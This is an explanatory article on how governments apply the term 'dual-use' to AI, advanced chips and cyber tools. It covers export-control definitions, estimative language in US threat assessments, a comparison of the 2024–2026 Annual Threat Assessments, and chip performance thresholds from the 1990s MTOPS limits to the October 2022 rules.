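# Dual-use framing of AI and advanced computing in national security threat assessments

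## What "dual-use" means and how a threat assessment is made

A dual-use item is a good, program or body of know-how with both civilian and military uses. Governments classify advanced computer chips, cyber tools and some artificial intelligence (AI) models as dual-use. They act on this classification by writing export controls, which require a licence before an item, or access to it, is provided to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. They also write threat assessments, which are official judgements of what an actor can do, what it intends and how likely harm is.

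A data-centre processor is a typical dual-use product. An online shop can use it to train a program that predicts what a customer will buy next, and an air force can use it to train one that picks out armoured vehicles in drone footage. The chip does much the same work either way, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and neither the hardware nor the invoice shows which program the buyer will train. The European Union widened its licence requirement for data-centre chips on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

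A government can infer from the sale of such a chip only that the buyer will have more computing power. Sales of dual-use items are routine: EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of them in 2024, about 3% of the goods that the bloc exported, according to figures in the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). A government needs further evidence to conclude that a sale poses a military threat. It also needs to settle what it means by "dual-use", because the term has at least two meanings.

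### Two meanings of one word

The older meaning distinguishes civilian uses from military ones and comes from trade law. Section 730.3 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The text is published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports. The regulations also cover purely civilian items, and some purely military ones that do not warrant the stricter rules for munitions, so a licence requirement does not prove that officials have found a military use.

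Terrorism was added to the definition later. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual use exports* (2001) contrasted commercial applications with "military and other strategic uses", and used "dual use" merely as a "convenient term" to distinguish the Commerce Department's items from those that other departments license.

The newer meaning of "dual-use" contrasts beneficial uses with harmful ones. In a letter printed in *Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Pennsylvania ethicist dates this meaning to the period after 2001 and connects it with Australian researchers who had inadvertently made a mousepox virus that was 100% lethal. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known to scientists as the Fink report, gives both meanings in one chapter. In arms control, the term refers to civilian technologies that also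 have military uses, while in the life sciences the dilemma is that techniques for "human betterment" can also be used for bioterrorism.

The distinction between civilian and military uses does not match the distinction between good and harmful ones. Packet switching, the technique beneath the internet, began as a way for military installations to communicate, according to The Conversation's *Defining dual use research*, and few people would call that a harm. A drug that treats post-traumatic stress in soldiers has a military use and does good. Contact-tracing software is civilian, but it raised fears of lasting surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) gives this last example and warns against equating civilian with good and military with bad.

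Taken literally, the benefit–harm meaning excludes almost nothing. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes although nobody blames the manufacturer. They propose limiting the term to technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence. The philosophical chapter *Concept of Dual Use* sets a similar limit, requiring that the harm either involve weapons or be large in scale. The 2023 US definition of a dual-use AI model was also of this kind, since it was based on serious risk to security or public health and not on military use as such.

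Arguments about dual-use technology go wrong when they start with one meaning of the term, usable for good or harm, and finish with the other, usable for civilian or military purposes. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to publish his work on an H5N1 bird flu virus that his laboratory had altered to spread more easily. The Dutch government insisted that he first obtain an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman said that he otherwise risked up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The fear was of harm from a terrorist or a laboratory accident, but the licence requirement came from trade law, which is concerned with whether an item has military uses and who will receive it. The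 CIDRAP article also confused the two meanings when it described the EU rules as covering information usable "for both good and bad purposes", since the EU list covers items with civilian and military uses.

The argument that an export licence is the right safeguard for a dangerous virus relies only on the word "dual-use", which is applied both to things that could do great harm and to items covered by export rules. A highly lethal virus makes a poor weapon for an army because nobody can control it after release, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult, as the Pennsylvania ethicist notes in Issues in Science and Technology. Licensing officers screen recipients, which they cannot do for a published journal article because anyone can read it. In reports from 2004 and 2017, the US National Academies rejected export controls for research of this kind.

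The Dutch courts never settled whether scientists need an export licence to publish research like Fouchier's. He got his licence in April 2012, and a district court upheld the requirement the following year. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* interpreted the ruling as covering future studies too. An appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015. According to a timeline from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, there was no case to decide because the licence had already been granted. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reported that the government still regarded the litigation as a vindication.

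A rival's purchase of chips does not by itself show that it is preparing harm. Most chip buyers are not armies, and armies also use chips for payroll and weather forecasting. The mistake comes from treating "dual-use" as if it meant "dangerous", when it means only that chips have military as well as civilian uses.

US policy on biological research now restricts funding based on both potential harm and nationality, and its title no longer includes "dual use". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier rules on "dual use research of concern" in July. It bars federal money for experiments that risk any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, and could significantly damage society. It also bars funding for all life-science research in a "country of concern". Purely computational design of new biological agents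 is exempt from the ban unless an "entity of concern" takes part, so the same study may or may not qualify for funding depending on the partner.

### Who writes the controls

BIS licenses dual-use exports, and the State Department licenses the items on the US Munitions List. The division between them is an administrative decision. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) describes a September 2026 rule, issued by the State Department with the Defense Department's agreement, that moves some underwater drones from the Munitions List to the Commerce regulations. Long-endurance drones of up to 8,000 pounds now stay on the Munitions List only if their navigation goes beyond waypoint following, station-keeping and collision avoidance, or if another entry covers them. Officials made the change because they had revised their view of how much military advantage such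 drones give, not because the drones had changed.

Much of what is on national lists comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum in which states agree common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how thirty-three states founded it in 1996 to succeed COCOM, the Cold War group in which NATO countries discussed their exports to outsiders. Officially it targets no state or group of states, and it issues no licences. The World Trade Organization explains that members decide by consensus and that their commitments are political. Each state applies the lists through its own law and at its own discretion. The United States places the dual-use list under its national-security controls, as the archived BIS page *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* shows. Members also notify each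 other of arms transfers twice a year and report when they refuse certain dual-use exports, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to try another country unnoticed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. Members can remove items from the control lists as well as add them. In 2025 they deleted certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant.

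The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can block a new control. After reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, the EU's member states agreed in May 2025 to control more items, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, without waiting for Wassenaar. The National Law Review explains that the EU added data-centre chips to its list in the same way in November 2026. A chip's presence on the EU list therefore does not show that Wassenaar's members agreed on its military importance.

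### Who writes the assessments, and in what words

US intelligence agencies produce the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report to Congress, and the Defense Department produces the Pentagon China report, a yearly account of China's military. Intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The directive forbids analysts to shape a judgement to suit a preferred policy. It does not bind the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which makes policy. Section 730.3 of the BIS export regulations requires only that an item "warrant" control, not an estimate of how likely the danger is.

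A threat assessment has four parts. Capability is what an actor can do with its equipment, people and knowledge. Intent is what the actor means to do. Likelihood is the chance that a stated event will happen, and the time horizon is the period in which it would happen. Capability and intent are customary headings, not terms from the directive, which requires analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. This requirement makes it possible to check a judgement later. For example, the forecast that a rival will probably have AI targeting in most of its brigades by 2030 can turn out false, but the forecast that it may one day use AI to find targets can hardly be proved wrong.

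Intent is usually the hardest part to establish. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, distinguished between facts that exist but that analysts know poorly and matters that nobody can know. He thought that whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia might have been unknowable, because the Soviets might not yet have decided. Similarly, the buyer of a data-centre chip may not have decided what it will train on the chip in three years' time. Kent still held that analysts should tell the reader exactly how likely they judged an attack on Yugoslavia to be.

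Directive 203 sets the terms, called estimative language, that analysts use to state how likely something is. It lists two columns of terms for seven levels of likelihood, and analysts choose terms from one column and avoid mixing them with terms from the other.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
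| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, which is separate from likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Analysts can judge an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one doubtful informant. Directive 203 bars them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. This caution stems partly from the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, contained confidence language that its drafters did not explain. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on analytic standards, and the first version of the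 directive followed in 2007.

Intelligence agencies have long sought fixed terms for likelihood, but such terms are imperfect. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. A separate CIA survey asked intelligence analysts and policy offices about 41 expressions of likelihood, and the policy offices consistently read them as lower probabilities than the analysts did. An official who reads "likely" in an assessment may therefore be less alarmed than the analyst intended.

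In practice, analysts also fall short of the directive. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used its framework; most contained a plain "likely" or "unlikely". He objects that the scale requires a precision no forecaster of human behaviour has. That objection is fair for the narrow bands at either end of the scale, but "likely" covers 25 percentage points, so a reader cannot tell a 56% judgement from a 79% one.

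### From a chip to the result of a war

An assessment that treats a civilian technology as a military threat depends on five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The technology has a military use.
2. The rival has the technology or will get it.
3. The rival means to use it for military purposes.
4. The rival's army can absorb it, which takes trained people, maintenance, data and units organised to use it.
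5. Its use will change the result of a conflict.

Engineers can show in a laboratory that the data-centre chip has a military use. Trade records and smuggling cases help show whether the rival gets the chip. Evidence of the rival's intent comes mostly from plans, speeches and policies, such as military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology and resources between its civilian and military sectors. Exercises and procurement can show whether the rival's military has absorbed the technology, though sometimes only combat does. The claim that the chip would affect the result of a conflict is the hardest to test in advance, because the other side adapts.

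Intent would be easier to judge if outsiders could see what the chips were doing. That depends on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. The National Research Council concluded that remote observation could not confirm whether biological research was legitimate or prohibited. Data centres present a similar problem because satellite images show their size and power supply but not the programs they run.

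The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its claims. Suppose analysts take the military use of the chip as certain and judge each of the other four claims "likely", given that the ones before it hold. If each of the four has a probability of 55%, the bottom of the "likely" band, the chain has a probability of 0.55 to the fourth power, or about 9%. At 80%, the top of the band, it is about 41%. The conclusion is therefore "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on the directive's own scale, even though each of the four claims is "likely". If each is "very likely" instead, the range is 41% to 81%. A reader who sees a page of separate "likely" judgements can easily become more certain of the conclusion than the judgements together justify.

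A concern can be reasonable even when its estimated probability is low. Directive 203 requires analysts to take particular care over alternatives when an improbable event could have a large impact, and a government cannot recall a chip after the sale. The claim that the chips would decide a war needs all five, but an official can defend a licence requirement by arguing only that the rival's army would probably use them.

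## What official assessments say about AI, chips and cyber threats

The US intelligence agencies have put AI in a different part of their Annual Threat Assessment in each of the past three years. In 2024 they discussed it mainly as a disruptive technology that crosses borders, in 2025 as something China and Russia were pursuing, and in March 2026 under its own heading. AI became more prominent, but the agencies' claims about it became harder to check. The 2024 and 2025 editions contain judgements about what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wanted from AI and about which chips Chinese factories could make, but the 2026 edition contains neither.

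### Three editions compared

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) discusses AI mainly in two places. In the chapter on China, the agencies wrote that the PLA was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. In a later chapter on transnational issues, under the heading "Disruptive Technology", they warned of deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video or audio), AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. They also described how AI could make drug discovery faster and cheaper. This combination is close to the benefit–harm meaning of "dual-use", although the agencies did not apply the term to AI.

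The Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI, 2024) said China was making progress on 7-nanometre chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining. It said China would struggle to make high-quality, cutting-edge chips in volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits. (Smaller nanometre labels indicate newer generations of chip manufacturing.) It also projected that China would produce 40% of all 28-nanometre chips, an older type, by 2025. ODNI released the assessment on 11 March 2024, when the information in it was already seven weeks old.

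ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) groups threats by actor, so it covers AI and chips under China and Russia instead of in a separate technology chapter. This edition contains the agencies' firmest language about AI. They judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and that the PLA "probably" planned to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks. On the scale in Directive 203, "almost certainly" means a likelihood of 95–99% and "probably" means 55–80%. The first judgement is that China has such a strategy, not that the strategy will succeed.

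The 2025 edition also reports that China held 39.3% of the world's capacity to make older logic chips. It says Russian manufacturers had mastered production only down to 65 nanometres, with a goal of mass-producing 28-nanometre chips by 2030.

In 2026 the agencies reorganized the report again, replacing the country chapters with regional ones (Russia Matters, *US Intel on Russia*). *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes three broad categories: the homeland, technological challenges (AI and quantum computing), and "diverse threat vectors".

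ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) states without qualification that China aims to lead in AI, where the agencies had previously written that it "almost certainly" had a strategy to do so. In 2025 the agencies wrote that a war between China and Taiwan, where manufacturers make most of the world's advanced chips, "would disrupt" US access to chip technology. In 2026 they wrote that it "may disrupt" that access. They did not explain either change. The 2026 assessment gives no nanometre figures and does not describe what the PLA does with AI.

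The agencies' wording on cyber threats has changed least, though the supporting detail varies. In the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions, they describe China as the "most active and persistent" cyber threat to the networks of the US government, private companies and critical infrastructure. In 2024 they wrote that Chinese operations "probably were intended" to prepare attacks on infrastructure in Guam. In 2025 they named two campaigns: Volt Typhoon, which gained access to critical infrastructure for use in a crisis, and Salt Typhoon, which compromised US telecommunications. The 2026 edition does not mention either campaign by name.

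The agencies also revised their account of what Chinese hackers would do in a war. They wrote that if Beijing believed a major conflict was imminent, it "would consider" (2024) or "could consider" (2025) aggressive operations against US infrastructure. Neither is much of a prediction. In 2026 they wrote that if the United States intervened over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks "probably" would cause significant but recoverable disruption to its transport sector. This judgement is better because it specifies a sector, a severity and a likelihood, although only a war could test it. In the same edition they made the much safer forecast that hostile cyber actors "almost certainly will continue" their activities.

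None of the three editions gives a confidence level for any judgement about AI, chips or cyber threats. The 2024 edition mentions such levels only in its discussion of unexplained health incidents among US personnel. The agencies also mix terms from the directive's two columns. One sentence on missile defence in the 2026 edition contains both "probably" and "likely", which cover the same range of probability. Readers who don't know this may look for a difference between them.

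### The AI passage of March 2026

The passage on AI in the 2026 edition has fifteen sentences. The table below sorts them by the kind of claim each makes, whether or not it is true. Recommendations have their own label because they do not assess a threat.

| Sentence | Claim in brief | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is a defining technology of the century and lets machines simulate human learning, creativity and autonomy | Capability |
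| 2 | Generative AI has sparked worldwide interest that is not slowing | Present fact |
| 3 | Humans must keep control of the machines | Recommendation |
| 4 | Leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage | Present fact |
| 5 | Other powers' progress is challenging US competitiveness and security advantages | Present fact |
| 6 | AI's impact on all industries and domains will grow in the coming years | Forecast |
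| 7 | AI has influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, a significant shift in warfare | Present fact |
| 8 | AI could help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous | Capability |
| 9 | AI lets intelligence analysts make sense of huge datasets quickly | Capability |
| 10 | These uses need careful engineering before wide deployment | Recommendation |
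| 11 | Advanced chips underpin the most advanced AI research | Present fact |
| 12 | Few regions make such chips, so governments want to make them at home | Present fact and intent |
| 13 | The US lead is driving other powers to build competing AI industries | Present fact |
| 14 | China is the most capable competitor and aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Capability and intent |
| 15 | China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad | Present fact |

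Eight of the fifteen sentences at least partly describe the present. The only forecast is that AI's impact will grow, which hardly anyone disputes, and the agencies give no measure of that growth. The only target date is 2030, which is when China aims to take the lead. The sentence about that aim would be true even if China were nowhere near the lead in 2030, because the agencies wrote only that China was trying.

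The passage contains no estimative language, such as "probably" or "almost certainly". Some of its claims don't need any, such as the undisputed one that training the largest models takes advanced chips. But the claim that other countries' progress is already challenging US security advantages is a debatable judgement, and the passage doesn't indicate how sure the agencies were of it or which advantages they had in mind.

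The sentence about recent conflicts matters most for the dual-use argument because it describes military use that has already happened. The agencies did not say which armies used AI, in which wars or with what results. They called the change a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare without saying how large it was, and three pages later they wrote that the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". Both statements can be true if armies pursue the same ends with faster means.

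Most of the passage treats AI as a contest for leadership in which the United States is ahead, others are catching up, and China wants to overtake. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees this as a structural shift towards treating technological rivalry as geopolitical competition, and expects it to put pressure on the federal government to reconsider cuts to research spending. The agencies never defined leadership, so nobody will be able to say in 2030 whether China has reached its goal. Leadership could mean having the best models, the most chips, the most users or the most useful military systems, and a country might lead on one measure while trailing on another.

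The passage supports only part of the five-step argument that a civilian technology is a military threat. The sentence about recent conflicts is evidence that AI has a military use, and the sentences about China's talent, data and funding are evidence that China has the technology. But the agencies say that China intends to lead in AI, not that it intends to use AI in war. They also do not address whether the PLA can absorb AI into its units or whether AI would change the result of a conflict. An official who wanted to justify an export control on chips would have to find evidence for these missing steps elsewhere.

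The agencies make testable forecasts on other subjects. In the same edition, they projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. AI is harder to forecast than missile production, and an unclassified report has to leave out a good deal. But the agencies could still have stated their uncertainty, as they did for quantum computing when they called the timeframe "unclear" and listed the technical obstacles. They also said the whole assessment focused mainly on threats in the next year, but the AI passage contains nothing a reader could check by March 2027.

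### Critics and defenders of the 2026 edition

In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, praise the technology chapter for treating AI and quantum computing as force multipliers for adversaries and for connecting them to the defence of critical infrastructure. Their praise is generous, because the AI passage mentions cyber operations in only part of one sentence and the cyber chapter does not mention AI.

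Montgomery and Yang's complaint that the agencies hedged on specific, ongoing cyber operations is better supported, since the assessment no longer names Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon. The written assessment mentions only AI's "potential" to influence cyber operations. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, was more specific when she presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), she described an August 2025 extortion operation in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions.

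Defense One also found no meaningful mention in the 2026 assessment of AI's role in election interference, disinformation or the spread of autocracy. In 2024 the agencies had judged that governments were "likely" to use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and in 2025 they had described AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts that pro-China actors had used to divide Americans. They gave no evidence in 2026 that such activity had declined. The day before the assessment came out, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

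The assessment omits foreign threats to US elections for the first time since 2017, according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she meant there was no foreign threat to the 2026 midterms. She answered that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence that showed one, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). A day later, she told a House hearing that the national security strategy's priorities had shaped the assessment, according to the newsletter Think Politics' *Intelligence report drops election threats for first time in a decade*.

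Gabbard's second answer also affects how to read the AI passage. A short report cannot cover everything, and choosing subjects by policy priority is not the same as bending judgements to fit a policy. But it does mean that a threat's absence does not show that the agencies think it is small. The Center for Climate & Security (2026) notes that climate change has been missing for two years running, after more than a decade of mentions. Similarly, AI's move to its own heading may reflect only greater White House interest in AI, and does not show that the agencies think the danger has grown.

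Others accuse the agencies of playing down China's plans. The agencies wrote that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline, and that the PLA continues to develop plans and capabilities for taking the island by force. In The Washington Times (2026), Captain Fanell, who spent nearly 30 years in US intelligence, calls it "blatantly wrong" to assert that the Chinese Communist Party has no plan to take Taiwan, a broader claim than the agencies made.

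The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wrote in the current edition of its China report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Despite the apparent contradiction, both this claim and the intelligence agencies' claim can be correct, because the department was describing capability and the agencies were describing intent.

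OODA Loop's opinion piece *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defends the agencies by arguing that critics should judge the assessment as a consensus-driven synthesis, not as a war plan or a public warning. Ranking adversaries by a threat score, for example, would not help members of the public who could not act on the ranking. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects operational detail, but a weaker defence of the AI passage, because the agencies were able to agree on a number and a date in their missile forecast. Consensus may also help explain why the AI passage is vague, since many agencies can agree to a sentence that rules almost nothing out.

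### Where the term "dual-use" appears

The agencies wrote "dual-use" eleven times across the three editions, and never about AI, computer chips as a class or cyber tools.

| Edition | Uses | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | Chinese supplies for Russia's arms industry; North Korean imports; biotechnology; chemicals for making fentanyl |
| 2025 | 3 | Chinese supplies for Russia's war (twice); chemicals for making fentanyl |
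| 2026 | 4 | Russian technologies and facilities in the Arctic; technologies for weapons of mass destruction; biotechnology; Chinese exports to Russia |

The assessments used "dual-use" in more than one sense. The Chinese exports are dual-use in the trade-law sense. The biotechnology passages are about new biological threats and, in 2026, the accidental release of pathogens, which fits the benefit–harm sense. The fentanyl chemicals fit neither definition neatly, because the contrast is between legal industry and illegal drug-making.

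The Annual Threat Assessment describes both military and civilian uses of AI but does not call it dual-use, so anyone who cites it as proof that US intelligence classifies AI that way is adding the term. The agencies were concerned mainly about the loss of US leadership, which would concern them even if AI had no military use, and they named economic competitiveness before national security.

The Department of War makes the dual-use argument explicitly. The fourth chapter of its report, on China's defence spending, resources and technology, surveys the missile, shipbuilding, armaments, aviation and AI industries, followed by a section titled "Investment in Chokepoint Technologies with Dual-Use Potential". A chokepoint here is an input that a country needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The department lists AI, biotechnology, quantum technology, advanced semiconductors, and advanced energy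 generation and storage as "crucial, dual-use, emerging technologies" that China wants to dominate. It then describes how China is trying to get around its shortage of high-performance AI chips.

In the fifth chapter, the department explains why the same five technologies worry it. Chinese companies and research institutes buy US components for work on these technologies, and many of these buyers have connections to the PLA, to military-civil fusion or to "state-sponsored initiatives". The department concludes that the risk of US technology and investment benefiting China's military is increasing. The word "connections" weakens this argument because it could cover anything from a weapons contract to a grant from a city government.

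The report is more specific than the Annual Threat Assessment about what the PLA might do with AI. It lists three military tasks for large language models: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for commanders and tailoring synthetic content for influence campaigns. The department wrote that advanced chips "will almost certainly underwrite" intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for future war built around AI. It also wrote that China's commercial AI "probably will benefit" some of the PLA's cyber operations, but gave no timeframe for either judgement.

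But the department also reported that the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare, and that the AI features of weapons displayed in 2024 were either modest or aspirational. Both findings bear on whether the PLA can absorb AI, which the intelligence agencies did not address in 2026.

The two reports differ partly because Congress asked for different things. The intelligence agencies have to cover every serious threat to the United States, from drug cartels to nuclear weapons, in about thirty pages. The Pentagon report covers a single country's military, so it assesses each technology by how the PLA could use it. That approach will turn up military potential in almost any advanced industry, which is a reason to look closely at the report's evidence of actual use.

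### How Europe, Japan and Britain sort technologies

The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom each have an official list of sensitive technologies, and each list serves a different purpose. In a recommendation of 3 October 2023, the European Commission named ten critical technology areas. It chose them based on how far a technology could transform whole sectors, the risk of "civil and military fusion" (that the technology could advance both civilian and military capabilities), and the risk that someone would use it to violate human rights.

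The European Commission asked member states to begin with advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies, and to assess their risks jointly with it by the end of 2023. It added that the list did not prejudge the outcome, so including a technology did not mean the Commission had already found it dangerous.

Japan uses its list to guide research support. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 defines "specified critical technologies" as advanced technologies that could endanger the nation if outsiders misused them or the research behind them, or if Japan came to depend on foreign products that use them and then lost access. The government named twenty fields for study, including AI, advanced computing, semiconductors and quantum science. A purely civilian technology could qualify under the second condition, which applies whether or not a technology is dual-use.

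When the UK's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, it required buyers to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of seventeen sectors. AI, computing hardware and quantum technologies each have their own sector. Another sector, called "military and dual-use", covers companies that work on items from the UK's export control lists.

Buyers who fail to notify can face penalties, so British officials had to define the sectors precisely enough for a lawyer to apply. The 2021 regulations' definition of AI covers only three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. The sector therefore includes a company whose software follows people across camera feeds but not one whose software only recommends recipes.

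## How performance thresholds decide which chips count as a military risk

While British officials define a sensitive AI company by what its software is for, American officials define a sensitive chip mostly by how fast it calculates. They therefore have to turn a judgement about a military threat into a number that an exporter can look up on a data sheet. They had to do the same for supercomputers in the 1990s, and several of the problems they had then have returned with AI chips.

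### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The US government measured supercomputers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure was theoretical because exporters calculated it from the machine's design instead of timing the machine on a real task. Exporting a computer above the limit to countries such as China, India and Russia required a licence. In January 1996 the limit for those countries was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. In August 2000 the government replaced these with a single limit of 28,000, which it raised to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. In *Export Controls* (2002), Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, counted seven revisions since 1993, which together had raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

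The changes came so fast that they overlapped. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling machines above a separate, lower limit, which was not due to rise to 28,000 MTOPS until February 2001. The department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) attributes the delay to a waiting period that Congress had imposed. By February the President had already announced the next increase.

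*Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of the supercomputer controls, examined two considerations for setting such a limit. The first is controllability, because some computers are so common that no government can stop their export. The second is how much computing power military applications need. A useful limit has to be above the performance of computers anyone can buy and no higher than what a weapons designer requires. If the military can do its work on machines that anyone can buy, no useful limit exists.

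In practice, officials set the limit based on which computers they thought they could control. In August 2000, they set it at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine with eight processors to be widely available in early 2001. The forecast came from the computer industry, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

A law passed for fiscal year 1998 required the President to justify every increase in the performance limit by reporting on foreign availability, all potential military uses of the newly decontrolled computers, and the effect of those uses on US security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses on machines up to the new limit. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one, so these were the uses directly affected by the increase. Defence officials told GAO that they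 lacked the resources to do their own review. They had taken their material from a 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, and had reported on three of its ten categories of use.

The 1998 study could not have settled the matter, because the US national security agencies gave few answers when asked which countries could use such computers productively and for which military purposes. Officials therefore knew what American weapons designers did with a 28,000-MTOPS machine, but not what Chinese or Indian designers could do with one.

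GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a prediction that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, industry had made its case informally. The only criterion that officials had taken seriously therefore depended on a sales forecast from companies that wanted the limit raised.

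MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a computer could do. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. A government-sponsored group of experts found in 1997 that delivered systems differed by a factor of two from their MTOPS ratings.

The largest gap in the controls was clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, two and a half times the limit the President set the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts such clusters as high-performance computers. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security", and in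 2000 GAO called the whole system ineffective because of clustering.

However, officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, and in October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that clusters did not match single high-performance machines. GAO used this conclusion in 2002 to argue against the increase to 190,000, which it said would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build. The two GAO reports contradict each other less than they seem to, because a cluster's military value depends on the calculation. Clusters do well on problems that split into independent pieces and badly on those where the processors must constantly exchange data.

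### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputing. BIS (2023) explained the military reasoning again when it revised the rule a year later. Developers train advanced AI models on such chips, and the models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. BIS added that China wanted the chips for this purpose, as part of its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

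In a later chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment and described advanced chips as necessary for military AI. But neither this reasoning nor the intelligence agencies' language determines a particular performance threshold. A government could accept both and still set the threshold at half or double the level BIS chose.

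The 2022 limits closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 when its speed in trillions of operations per second was multiplied by the bit length of each operation, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. The rule included data exchange because a large AI model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave the processors idle.

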